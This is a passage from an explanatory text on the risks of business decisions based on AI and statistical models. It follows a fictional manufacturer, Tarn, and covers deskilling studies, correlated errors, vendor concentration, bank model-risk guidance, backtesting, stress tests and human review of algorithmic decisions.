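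Minimising performative risk may be a poor goal. Suppose Tarn cancels all its orders with a supplier whose score reaches 90%, and cancellation always bankrupts the supplier. A model that gave every supplier a score of 100% would then always be right, so its performative risk would be zero. A firm should therefore compare models by the losses from the resulting decisions as well as by forecast accuracy.

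A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If Tarn responds to a score of 30% by paying Brill's invoices early, which cuts the chance of failure to 5%, most such warnings will look like false alarms. Staff may then stop acting on them, even though doing so helped keep suppliers in business. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

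How much this matters depends on how much Brill relies on Tarn. If Tarn buys 2% of Brill's thermostats and halves its orders, Brill will hardly be affected. The effect is greater when the customer is large, or when many customers act on the same score.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When Tarn rejects a supplier, it never learns how that supplier would have done. This can make its screening software look better than it is. Suppose the software screens 1,000 suppliers and accepts 500, of which 450 deliver well. Tarn sees a success rate of 90%, but two very different situations could produce that rate.

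| | 800 of the 1,000 are good | 550 of the 1,000 are good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 450 good, 50 bad | 450 good, 50 bad |
| Rejected | 350 good, 150 bad | 100 good, 400 bad |
| Success rate that Tarn sees | 90% | 90% |
| Correct decisions overall | 60% | 85% |

If 800 of the 1,000 suppliers are good, Tarn could have picked at random and succeeded 80% of the time, and 70% of the software's rejections were mistakes. Tarn could test this by giving small trial orders to 20 rejected suppliers chosen at random. About 14 would do well if 800 suppliers are good, and about four if 550 are. Tarn would have to accept that some trial orders would go badly.

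Missing outcomes can also make the software misjudge suppliers. Suppose it rejects newly founded suppliers unless they have exceptional references. The new firms in Tarn's records will then have done well. If the software refits itself to those records but the references are left out, it may start treating new firms in general as safe.

Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives a similar example from hiring. Software can pick five of 100 applicants in seconds, but it may reject an excellent candidate who doesn't fit its statistical model. Human recruiters reject good candidates too, and they don't find out what became of them either. But recruiters differ in whom they reject, so a firm with several recruiters will sometimes hire someone whom one of them would have rejected, and learn from the result.

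### Doctors without their AI

A firm also relies on its staff to notice when software is wrong, and staff who use software every day may get worse at this. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed on days without it.

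Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It then switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The team compared examinations from roughly three months before the introduction with those from three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

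| | Colonoscopies | Share that found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained significantly lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. With the tool on, the rate was no higher than before. The researchers suggest that some of the benefit AI has shown in randomised trials may come from worse performance by doctors in the comparison group, if they had also become used to AI.

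The fall in detection may have other causes. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also asks whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or had only changed their habits. The centre with the highest original detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which could partly be a return to normal after a lucky period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

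van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job once a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors call their work hypothesis-generating.

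A later study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped, and measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the tool and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but once adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the initial one.

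These results don't contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be real but temporary. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors became worse at detecting. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The tool hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

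*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for loss of skill as one contested observational study, a pattern from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. In aviation, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Diagnosing and deciding are closer to a purchasing manager's work than spotting a growth on a screen is.

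Short experiments have had conflicting results on whether using AI harms people's later performance without it, possibly because people use AI in different ways. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the declines were concentrated among participants who had asked the AI for answers, while those who used it in other ways did about as well as before or better. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways. The randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm once participants lost access, and a modest gain for less educated people, but it tested all participants immediately afterwards.

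A loss of skill would cost Tarn money even while its software was working. Together, the detector and the purchasing manager's phone calls miss about 2.2 of every ten supplier problems. If she gets out of practice and her calls uncover 40% of what the detector misses instead of 60%, that rises to 3.2.

### When a firm stops learning

Firms also learn from differences between their employees. Suppose Tarn has ten buyers. One visits factories, another asks where suppliers get their metal, and a third checks suppliers' staff turnover. Some of these habits are useless, but Tarn can discover a good one only if somebody has it. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, argue that replacing people's decisions with a model reduces this variety. People also know less about the reasons behind a routine, because the model works from statistical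 patterns. Tarn's staff may know that the software rejects suppliers with high staff turnover, but not why turnover matters or when it doesn't.

They argue that these changes can worsen *learning myopia*, a tendency to focus on what works here and now. Tarn would get better at choosing among familiar suppliers by familiar criteria, but worse at noticing when those criteria no longer fit. Their argument is theoretical, and they say some conditions may weaken or strengthen the effect. Balasubramanian later noted that they had not considered generative AI, which might take in more of what people know.

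Evidence from firms is mixed. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, found signs of lost skill in judging applicants, especially among junior staff. Some recruiters feared that they couldn't do parts of the job without the technology, and one was practising without ChatGPT in case she lost access to her account. Interviews can reveal such worries but can't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

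The best evidence against a loss of skill comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. During unexpected outages, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, so they seem to have learned from it.

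This assistant had learned from successful conversations, so its users read good examples all day. Tarn's risk score is a single number, so the purchasing manager learns little about suppliers from it. Whether people gain or lose skills by using AI may depend partly on whether it shows them how to do the work.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, also find that AI can help firms learn. They trace productivity gains from AI investment to lasting, firm-specific knowledge that workers build on the job. But the gains come from jobs that require AI skills, so the study is weaker evidence about managers who only receive a system's recommendations.

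A firm may decide that some loss of skill is acceptable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models mathematically which workers a profit-maximising firm would keep actively involved once AI is better at the work. Keeping workers involved preserves a skill that the firm needs when the AI fails. But workers can take that skill to another employer, so the firm may pay to preserve it and then lose it to a rival.

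### Ten opinions that count as one

A firm often asks several people about an important decision, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Let each of *n* people's errors have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

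The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not, so adding people can never bring the variance below ρσ².

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average of ten opinions | Equivalent number of independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.19σ² | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.37σ² | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.73σ² | 1.4 |

Suppose Tarn's ten buyers start consulting the same model before they meet, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The model may also make each buyer more accurate, but to keep the group's average estimate as good as before, each buyer's error variance would have to fall to 0.19/0.73, or 26%, of its old value. That means roughly halving each buyer's typical error. If the model cuts the typical error by only a third, the group's average estimate gets worse even though every buyer improves. The buyers would probably also find the meeting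 more reassuring, because people who have read the same answer tend to agree.

### "The Flattening"

Correlated errors can also make bad periods worse even when each person decides separately. Suppose each of Tarn's ten buyers makes one major decision a quarter and gets it wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Five or more will be wrong in the same quarter about once in 150 years. Then suppose they all follow the same model. In 95% of quarters each buyer is wrong only 3% of the time, but in the other 5%, when conditions are unusual, each is wrong 60% of the time. The average error rate falls from 10% to about 6%, but five or more buyers are wrong in the same quarter about once every six years. Tarn would have a 54% chance of seeing no unusual quarter in its first three years with the model.

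Hatmi (2026), a Cambridge mathematics student, builds a larger simulation of the same kind in *The Flattening*, an essay entered for a risk prize run with the consultancy McKinsey. One of its examples is a product-design experiment in which nine people who used ChatGPT all named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

The simulated firm has 200 employees. In most quarters conditions are stable and the AI is reliable on a broad range of tasks. In 8% of quarters that range shrinks just as a shock hits the whole firm. When employees adopt AI without safeguards, average errors fall by 38% compared with a firm that has no AI, measured productivity rises by 54%, and the worst quarterly losses (the 99th percentile, exceeded in only one quarter in 100) rise by 56%. Hatmi also gives a 94% rise in these losses, which seems to add the effect of staff making 25% more decisions (1.56 × 1.25 is about 1.95).

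Hatmi describes this as a stress test rather than a forecast. It shows that average errors can fall while the worst losses grow, but the sizes of these changes depend on its assumptions. The most important assumption is that the AI becomes unreliable when the shock arrives. This is plausible, since Zillow's price forecasts failed in a housing market unlike any in its records. But some shocks, such as a warehouse fire, don't make a forecasting model less reliable.

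The 8% comes from how often IT projects fail catastrophically, which may have little to do with how often AI misleads a whole workforce. It also affects what the 99th percentile measures, because when crises occur in 8% of quarters, that percentile always falls in a crisis. If crises occurred in fewer than 1% of quarters, the 99th percentile would mostly reflect ordinary quarters, where AI reduces errors, and could show an improvement.

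The simulation also assumes that the share of employees who follow the AI rises from 69% at the start to 80% after five years. Hatmi cites Shaw and Nave's experiments on deference, but those used short puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Employees who see the consequences of their decisions might follow the AI less.

Hatmi writes that the Polish doctors' skill did not recover after they lost the tool. The study of those doctors did not test for recovery, and Pedersen and colleagues, who did, found no lasting loss of skill. However, this error hardly affects the simulation's result, because varying the rate of skill loss changes the worst losses by only about 3%. The correlation between errors in different decisions, which firms seldom measure, has the largest effect, changing the worst losses by 13.7%.

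### Many firms, one vendor

Firms that never speak to one another can make the same mistake if they buy the same software. Suppose a supplier, Brill, has ten equal customers and goes bankrupt if it loses five of them in a year. If each customer judges for itself and has a 5% chance of wrongly dropping Brill, the chance that five or more do so is about 1 in 16,000. Now suppose all ten buy the same risk score and drop Brill whenever it is high. The score is a sensible purchase for each customer, because it is wrongly high only 2.5% of the time, half the customers' own error rate. But when it is wrong, all ten leave together, so Brill's chance of bankruptcy from this cause is 1 in 40, about 400 times higher. The vendor can then count the bankruptcy as a correct prediction, even though the score caused it.

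Real customers would not all react the same way, and some would phone Brill first. The example still shows why no single firm can see this risk in its own records, and why buying a more accurate score doesn't remove it.

Regulators have worried about this mostly in finance. Hatmi cites two reports from 2025. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned about dependence on outside suppliers of AI. The European Systemic Risk Board, which does similar work for the EU, identified uniform models and a small number of providers as weaknesses of the whole system. Hatmi also cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers receive 88% of what companies spend on AI.

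Hatmi compares the danger to the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost large US firms an estimated $5.4 billion. The comparison fits the number of firms affected, but the crashes were obvious at once, whereas ten firms that wrongly drop a supplier may never find out that they made a mistake.

Using several vendors helps only if their models make different mistakes. In Hatmi's simulation, spreading work across providers cuts the extra worst-case loss by about 15%. But Hatmi, citing other researchers, writes that leading models share 60% of their errors. Two vendors may even use the same underlying model, so a firm should ask about that before paying for both.

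### When a shared model reduces risk

People's judgements are often inconsistent as well as wrong, and a shared model can remove the inconsistency. Suppose Tarn gives all ten buyers the same supplier's file and asks each to estimate the chance that the supplier will fail. Their estimates average five percentage points too high and vary around that average with a standard deviation of ten points. Mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, so a buyer's typical error is √(25 + 100), or about 11 points. A model that is always eight points too high is more accurate than a typical buyer, even though its bias is larger and everyone who uses it makes the same mistake.

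The average of all ten buyers' estimates would be even more accurate, with a typical error of about six points if their errors are independent. But Tarn can't ask ten people about each of its 200 suppliers. It could use the model for most suppliers and collect separate opinions on the few whose failure would stop production.

A shared model can also spread good practice. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, less experienced and less skilled customer-service agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. In both cases, a firm might do better by letting its best people use the tool less.

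Sharing is safest when each mistake is small, affects one customer and comes to light quickly. If a customer complains about a wrong reply on refunds, the company can correct it for every agent at once, which is faster than correcting ten people's separate habits. Tarn's supplier scores don't meet these conditions, because one wrong score can stop production for three months, and Tarn may not find out the score was wrong for a year.

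## How firms test the models they rely on

Tarn can test its scores for errors instead of waiting for a supplier to collapse. Such testing is part of managing *model risk*, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Banks face this risk when they lend according to credit scores, as do airlines that forecast seat prices and restaurants that predict which dishes will sell. Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata (2022), in *Managing New Technology*, describe the management of model risk as most developed in financial services, which had to rethink its approach to risk after the 2008 financial crisis.

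### What US regulators recommend

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance on model risk that US banks had used since 2011. Bankers know the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by its number, SR 26-2. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

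The agencies divide model validation into three parts. Reviewers check *conceptual soundness* by examining the model's design, assumptions and data, normally before anyone relies on it. At Tarn, they would ask why sales in the model return to normal straight after a stoppage, and why its new supplier never fails. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works when products, customers or markets change. Zillow had tested its price forecasts on historical data, which is a form of outcomes analysis, but the housing market then changed.

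The agencies also recommend *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Tarn would struggle to find all three in one person. Its analyst understands the simulator but isn't independent, because she built it. An outside accountant is independent, but may not realise that a simulator that redraws past days can never produce a new kind of crisis. A new recruit with a statistics degree might realise this, but might lack the standing to persuade the sales director.

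Testing models one at a time can miss an assumption that several of them share, so the agencies also recommend assessing the combined risk of all a bank's models. Suppose Tarn's supplier score and its demand forecast each have a 5% chance of failing badly in any year. Both will fail in the same year about once every 400 years if they fail for unrelated reasons, but once every 20 years if both fail only when the ports close.

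How much testing a model needs depends on its *materiality*, which the agencies judge by the model's purpose and the size of the business it affects. A bank may do little more with a minor model than list it and watch whether its use grows. The agencies don't count simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, as a model. Tarn's comparison of €950,000 with €970,000 is such arithmetic, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that sales recover at once.

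This guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act if the bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. It is also hard to tell how much such guidance helps. The 2011 version had been out for nine months when JPMorgan brought in the VaR model that halved its reported risk. That one failure doesn't show that the guidance was useless, and outsiders can't count the bad models it kept out of use.

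### Generative AI is out of scope

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If Tarn were a large bank, the guidance would cover its supplier score but not its synthetic respondents, which are harder to validate. Banks have to choose their own controls for such tools, and a contributor to American Banker complains in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Those concerns may soon matter more, because the OCC observed in May that banks may use generative AI and agents more widely for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

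The agencies announced in April that they would soon publish a request for information, a formal call for comments, on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents (OCC's *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The request was still a plan in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there was no sign of it by the end of November. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' computer systems (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

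On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. It uses the US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence", and places no new requirements on banks. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows, even if the software is simple. A basic program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. The OCC also suggests monitoring average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose answers vary, or whose behaviour changes with updates and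 prompts.

UK regulators seem to draw the boundary more widely. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, has its own model risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in 2024. According to Moody's' *One inventory, one lifecycle*, SS1/23 extended model risk management to more decision-support tools and to AI components within a bank's workflows. On that reading, a British bank would have to consider its synthetic respondents under the same principles as its credit scores. Moody's sells risk software to banks, so it benefits from a wide reading. More recently, the Bank of England has been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans in case AI disrupts financial markets, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

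### Counting a bank's bad days

Value at risk (VaR) is unusually easy to test because a bank gets a new forecast and a new result every trading day. Suppose a bank's model puts its 99% one-day VaR at €10 million. If the model is right, the bank will lose more than €10 million on about one day in 100. A *backtest* counts the days when the loss exceeded the forecast, which are called breaches.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, puts a bank in a green zone if it has four or fewer breaches in 250 trading days, or about a year. Five to nine breaches put it in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red one. If the chance of a breach is *p* each day and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* breaches is

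(250 choose *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

The table compares a correct model with one that understates the risk, so that breaches happen twice as often as they should.

| Breaches in 250 days | Correct model (*p* = 1%) | Twice as many breaches (*p* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% |

A year in the green zone is therefore weak evidence. It only doubles the odds that the model is correct rather than breached twice as often as it should be (0.89/0.44). Four years of data would distinguish the two much better. If the bank accepted up to 14 breaches in 1,000 days, a correct model would pass 92% of the time and the faulty one only 10%. But the bank's holdings will probably have changed over those four years, so the oldest results may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy on today's portfolio.

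The count also doesn't reflect how large the losses were. A bank that exceeded its VaR twice in a year would stay in the green zone even if it lost €500 million on one of those days. The dates of the breaches matter too, because three in one week suggest that the model was slow to adjust when markets became more volatile.

### Testing a yearly decision

Most business decisions recur far less often than once per trading day. Suppose that once a year Tarn makes a major decision about a supplier that its model gives a 20% chance of failing, when the real chance is 40%. If Tarn keeps the model when three or fewer of ten such suppliers fail, a correct model would pass 88% of the time and this one would pass 38% of the time. Tarn would need ten years to test its model about as well as the bank tests its own in one year. Tarn would need 250 years to match the bank's 250-day test for a loss that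 should happen once in 100 years.

Tarn can speed this up by also testing the model on suppliers that didn't involve a big decision. If the model gives each of Tarn's 200 suppliers a 5% chance of failing within the year, about ten should fail. If the real risk is twice as high, about 20 will. If Tarn accepts the model when no more than 14 fail, it will accept a correct model 92% of the time and one that understates the risk by half 9% of the time. That is about as good as a test using four years of daily VaR results.

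This works only if suppliers fail independently. If 15 close because they all bought metal from one plant, Tarn has learned about one event rather than 15. Tarn should also record the forecasts before the outcomes are known, and separately analyse any supplier whose orders it cut because of the score, since the cut may have caused the supplier to fail.

Tarn could also test shorter forecasts, such as the number of late deliveries next month, and get 12 results a year. But late deliveries are only a proxy for bankruptcies, and a model can be good at predicting them and still be bad at predicting bankruptcies.

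### Working backwards from ruin

Outcomes analysis can't reveal a risk that has not yet caused a loss. To look for such risks, firms can run a *reverse stress test*, which starts with a ruinous outcome and works back to what could cause it. Suppose Tarn normally sells 100,000 kettles a year at a profit of €10 each, and must repay €600,000 of loans a year from that €1,000,000. It can't make the repayments if it loses more than 40,000 sales, or nearly five months of production.

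Tarn would lose only 25,000 sales if Brill failed, so something else would have to account for another 15,000. Tarn could lose that many if retailers gave a fifth of Tarn's shelf space to a rival for the other nine months. A computer can find this combination if the model has a variable for shelf space. Alternatively, the replacement supplier might also fail to deliver. A group that considers this will probably ask what could stop both suppliers at once, and phoning each supplier would lead the group to the metal plant.

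The test produces a list of ways to fail, but not the likelihood of each. It also can't reveal a cause that is missing from the model and that no participant suspects.

In a *premortem*, which relies on people alone, participants imagine that a plan has already failed, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. Suppose each of Tarn's ten buyers has a 10% chance of thinking of a shared source of metal as a cause. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them writes it down is 65%. If they first ask the same language model for ideas, or let the most senior buyer speak first, that chance could fall towards 10%.

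Premortems also raise many false alarms. If the buyers list 40 causes and each costs €50 to check, Tarn will spend €2,000 and probably find that most don't matter. That is still far less than the €250,000 cost of a stoppage. Measuring how well either method works would be difficult because the relevant events are rare, which is also the problem with comparing planners and simulations.

### Planting faults

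A firm can test a monitor by planting a known problem in its data. Tarn could invent 20 failing suppliers, give them late deliveries and unpaid bills, and mix their records with the real ones. If the monitor flags 18 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. That range is wide, but a year of real cases would give Tarn less evidence, because there are only about ten and Tarn never hears about some of them.

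If the purchasing manager doesn't know which suppliers are fake, Tarn can also see how many of the alerts she acts on. Somebody else has to keep a list of the fakes and delete them afterwards, or the software will refit itself to suppliers that don't exist.

The result applies only to the kinds of fault that Tarn inserts. If a finance service now pays struggling suppliers' bills on time, but Tarn copies its fake suppliers from old failures, the detector will still catch about 90% of the fakes while missing more than half of the real problems. To measure this, Tarn would have to invent suppliers that fail in the new way. The metal plant's closure is even harder to test for, because the data has no field where an employee could enter it. An employee who tried would discover this gap, but only because she already knew about the plant.

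Tarn can estimate how many problems it is missing by comparing two separate ways of finding them. Suppose that over several years the detector found 50 problems and phone calls found 60, including 30 that the detector also found. The calls therefore found 60% of the detector's 50. If they also found 60% of all problems, there were 100 in total. The detector and the calls together found 80, so both missed 20. This estimate is too low if the detector and the calls tend to miss the same problems.

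### Correcting simulated customers with real ones

Tarn can test its synthetic respondents by asking real customers the same question. It should choose customers it has not surveyed before, since the model may have been trained on older surveys, or its builders may have adjusted it to fit those surveys.

The real answers can also correct the simulated ones. Suppose Tarn builds digital twins of 10,000 customers, and 3% of the twins refuse to pay €42. It then surveys another 400 customers and finds that 7% of them refuse, compared with 2% of their twins. The twins' figure is five percentage points too low in this group, so Tarn adds five points to the 3% and estimates that 8% of the 10,000 customers would refuse.

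This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. In its general form, the estimate is

λ × (average answer of the 10,000 twins) + average over the 400 people of (person's answer − λ × twin's answer)

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the twins count. When λ is 0, Tarn ignores the twins and gets the survey's 7%. When λ is 1, it gets 8%. The extra point comes from the fact that the 400 customers' twins were less likely to refuse than the other twins, which suggests that Tarn happened to survey unusually loyal people. Raising the estimate to allow for this makes sense only if the customers with loyal twins are themselves more loyal.

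The saving therefore depends on the correlation ρ between people's answers and those of their own twins. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use earlier statistical results to show that twins can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most

ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)

where *n* is the number of real people and *N* is the number of extra twins. With a huge number of twins this approaches ρ², which is the share of the variation between people that the twins can predict. The firm still needs real people to measure the rest.

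| Reduction in real respondents | Correlation needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

The twins in Peng and colleagues' mega-study had an average correlation of 0.197. At that level, even an unlimited number of twins would save Tarn only about 16 of its 400 interviews.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 12 experiments from the same public dataset, Twin-2K-500. Each experiment compared two groups who saw different versions of a question, so the researchers subtracted each group's average before calculating the correlation. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260, which would reduce the number of people needed by at most 6.7%. In one experiment, on how the wording of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for humans), but the correlation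 was 0.003. A firm that checked only the average would have thought these twins could replace people, even though their answers gave almost no information about which people would differ from the rest of their group.

The team also simulated a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed, and tested whether twins could make up for the lost precision. At the original sample sizes, the twins never did so in 500 attempts for each of the 12 experiments.

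These twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and many of the experiments had little to do with the personal details in the prompts. So the researchers tried six models, including GPT-5.4, on a survey of how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, where a person's party obviously matters. In each of the three model families, the newer version came closer to the human averages. But the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, and it required setting λ from the whole survey. When the researchers estimated λ from a smaller sample, as a firm would have to, adding the twins often made the result less precise than using the human answers alone.

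Real answers were much better for correcting the twins' averages. With 500 of them, GPT-5.4's average error fell from 26.5 points to 3.7, but Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 29 points no matter how many answers the researchers added. A firm that has 500 real answers can also average those directly, which makes correcting the twins' average less useful.

The twins could still work better for Tarn's question about kettles, and Tarn can check this cheaply. Once it has surveyed 400 customers, it can run their twins and calculate the correlation for that question. But both the correction and the correlation may differ for the next question.

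### Models that a firm cannot inspect

Tarn bought its supplier score from a vendor and can't see how it works. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methods, but still recommend that banks validate the model.

A firm can do outcomes analysis without seeing inside the model. The University of Michigan team, for example, tested Epic's sepsis model using only the model's scores and the hospital's own patient records. Tarn can likewise compare the vendor's scores with later failures among its own suppliers.

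Design is harder to check from outside. Tarn can ask the vendor which countries and industries the data cover, and what counts as a failure. If the vendor won't answer, Tarn can submit the same supplier's file several times, changing one detail each time. If the score rises with the number of unpaid bills but doesn't change with the source of the supplier's metal, the model probably ignores that source. This test can only find omissions that Tarn thinks to check for, and it can't show whether the model gives the other details sensible weights.

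A vendor can also change a model after the buyer has tested it. Steptoe says ordinary technology controls may miss risks such as vendor systems whose abilities change without the bank seeing it. Tarn could keep 50 old supplier files and have the vendor's software score them again every month. If the model always gives the same file the same score, any difference reveals a change. A language model's answers vary even when the model has not changed, so Tarn would have to run each file several times and look for a shift larger than the usual variation. Tarn would need new outcomes to find out whether a change was an improvement.

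Contracts can help with this. Steptoe suggests that banks consider requiring notice of important changes and agreeing who pays for losses that the AI causes. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) recommends writing limits that a bank can test, such as which accounts an AI agent may use and when it must stop and ask a person. Small buyers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that US agencies have publicly raised concerns about how the few companies that supply core banking systems treat community banks.

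In September the agencies also proposed new guidance on outside suppliers to replace the 2023 version, which they think implied "an impossible goal of risk elimination". The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the new version, like SR 26-2, would not be enforceable. Banks could match their checks to the risk of each supplier and accept some remaining risk. This would save effort on low-risk suppliers, but a bank that wrongly judged a vendor's model to be low-risk would also check it less.

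### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for if it is likely enough to improve a decision. Suppose Tarn thinks it equally likely that 3% or 7% of customers would leave after the price rise. With a 20% chance that Brill fails, switching suppliers raises expected profit by €20,000 a year if 3% leave and lowers it by €20,000 if 7% leave. Without more information, switching and staying have the same expected profit. If Tarn knew which percentage was right, it would switch only if it was 3%, and would be €10,000 a year better off on average.

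A survey can provide most of this benefit. The table assumes that each interview costs €20, people answer truthfully, and Tarn switches if fewer than 5% say they would leave.

| Customers surveyed | Cost | Expected benefit in the first year | Benefit less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | €1,000 | €5,000 | €4,000 |
| 100 | €2,000 | €6,500 | €4,500 |
| 400 | €8,000 | €9,400 | €1,400 |

The survey of 400 is the most accurate, but the survey of 100 is the better purchase for a decision that lasts a year. If the decision lasts five years, the benefits are five times as large and the survey of 400 is the better purchase. If the chance of Brill failing were 40% instead of 20%, Tarn should switch unless it would lose more than 10% of its customers. It would then switch whether the survey result was 3% or 7%, so the survey would be a waste of money.

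The agencies' emphasis on materiality follows similar reasoning, since a bank gains more from testing a model that affects large decisions. But a firm can do this calculation only for errors it has already thought of. If half of Brill's risk comes from the metal plant, Tarn's planned switch is worth €945,750 a year. Switching to a supplier that charged the same as the planned replacement but bought its metal elsewhere would be worth €970,000 a year. A premortem that led Tarn to such a supplier would gain it €24,250 a year and take ten people perhaps an hour. Tarn could not have worked out that gain until somebody had thought of the plant.

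## How people can check AI-informed decisions

A model that passes every test can still be wrong when it informs a real decision. The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the model's answer and can reject it. Reviewers often fail to improve the result, so a firm should find out when they help before relying on them.

### When review makes things worse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents on algorithms used by bodies such as courts, police forces and welfare offices. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, or require "meaningful" oversight by someone who can overrule the algorithm, understands it and doesn't depend on it.

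Green argues that most evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. An agency can get around a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Even reviewers who try can badly misjudge the software's accuracy. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

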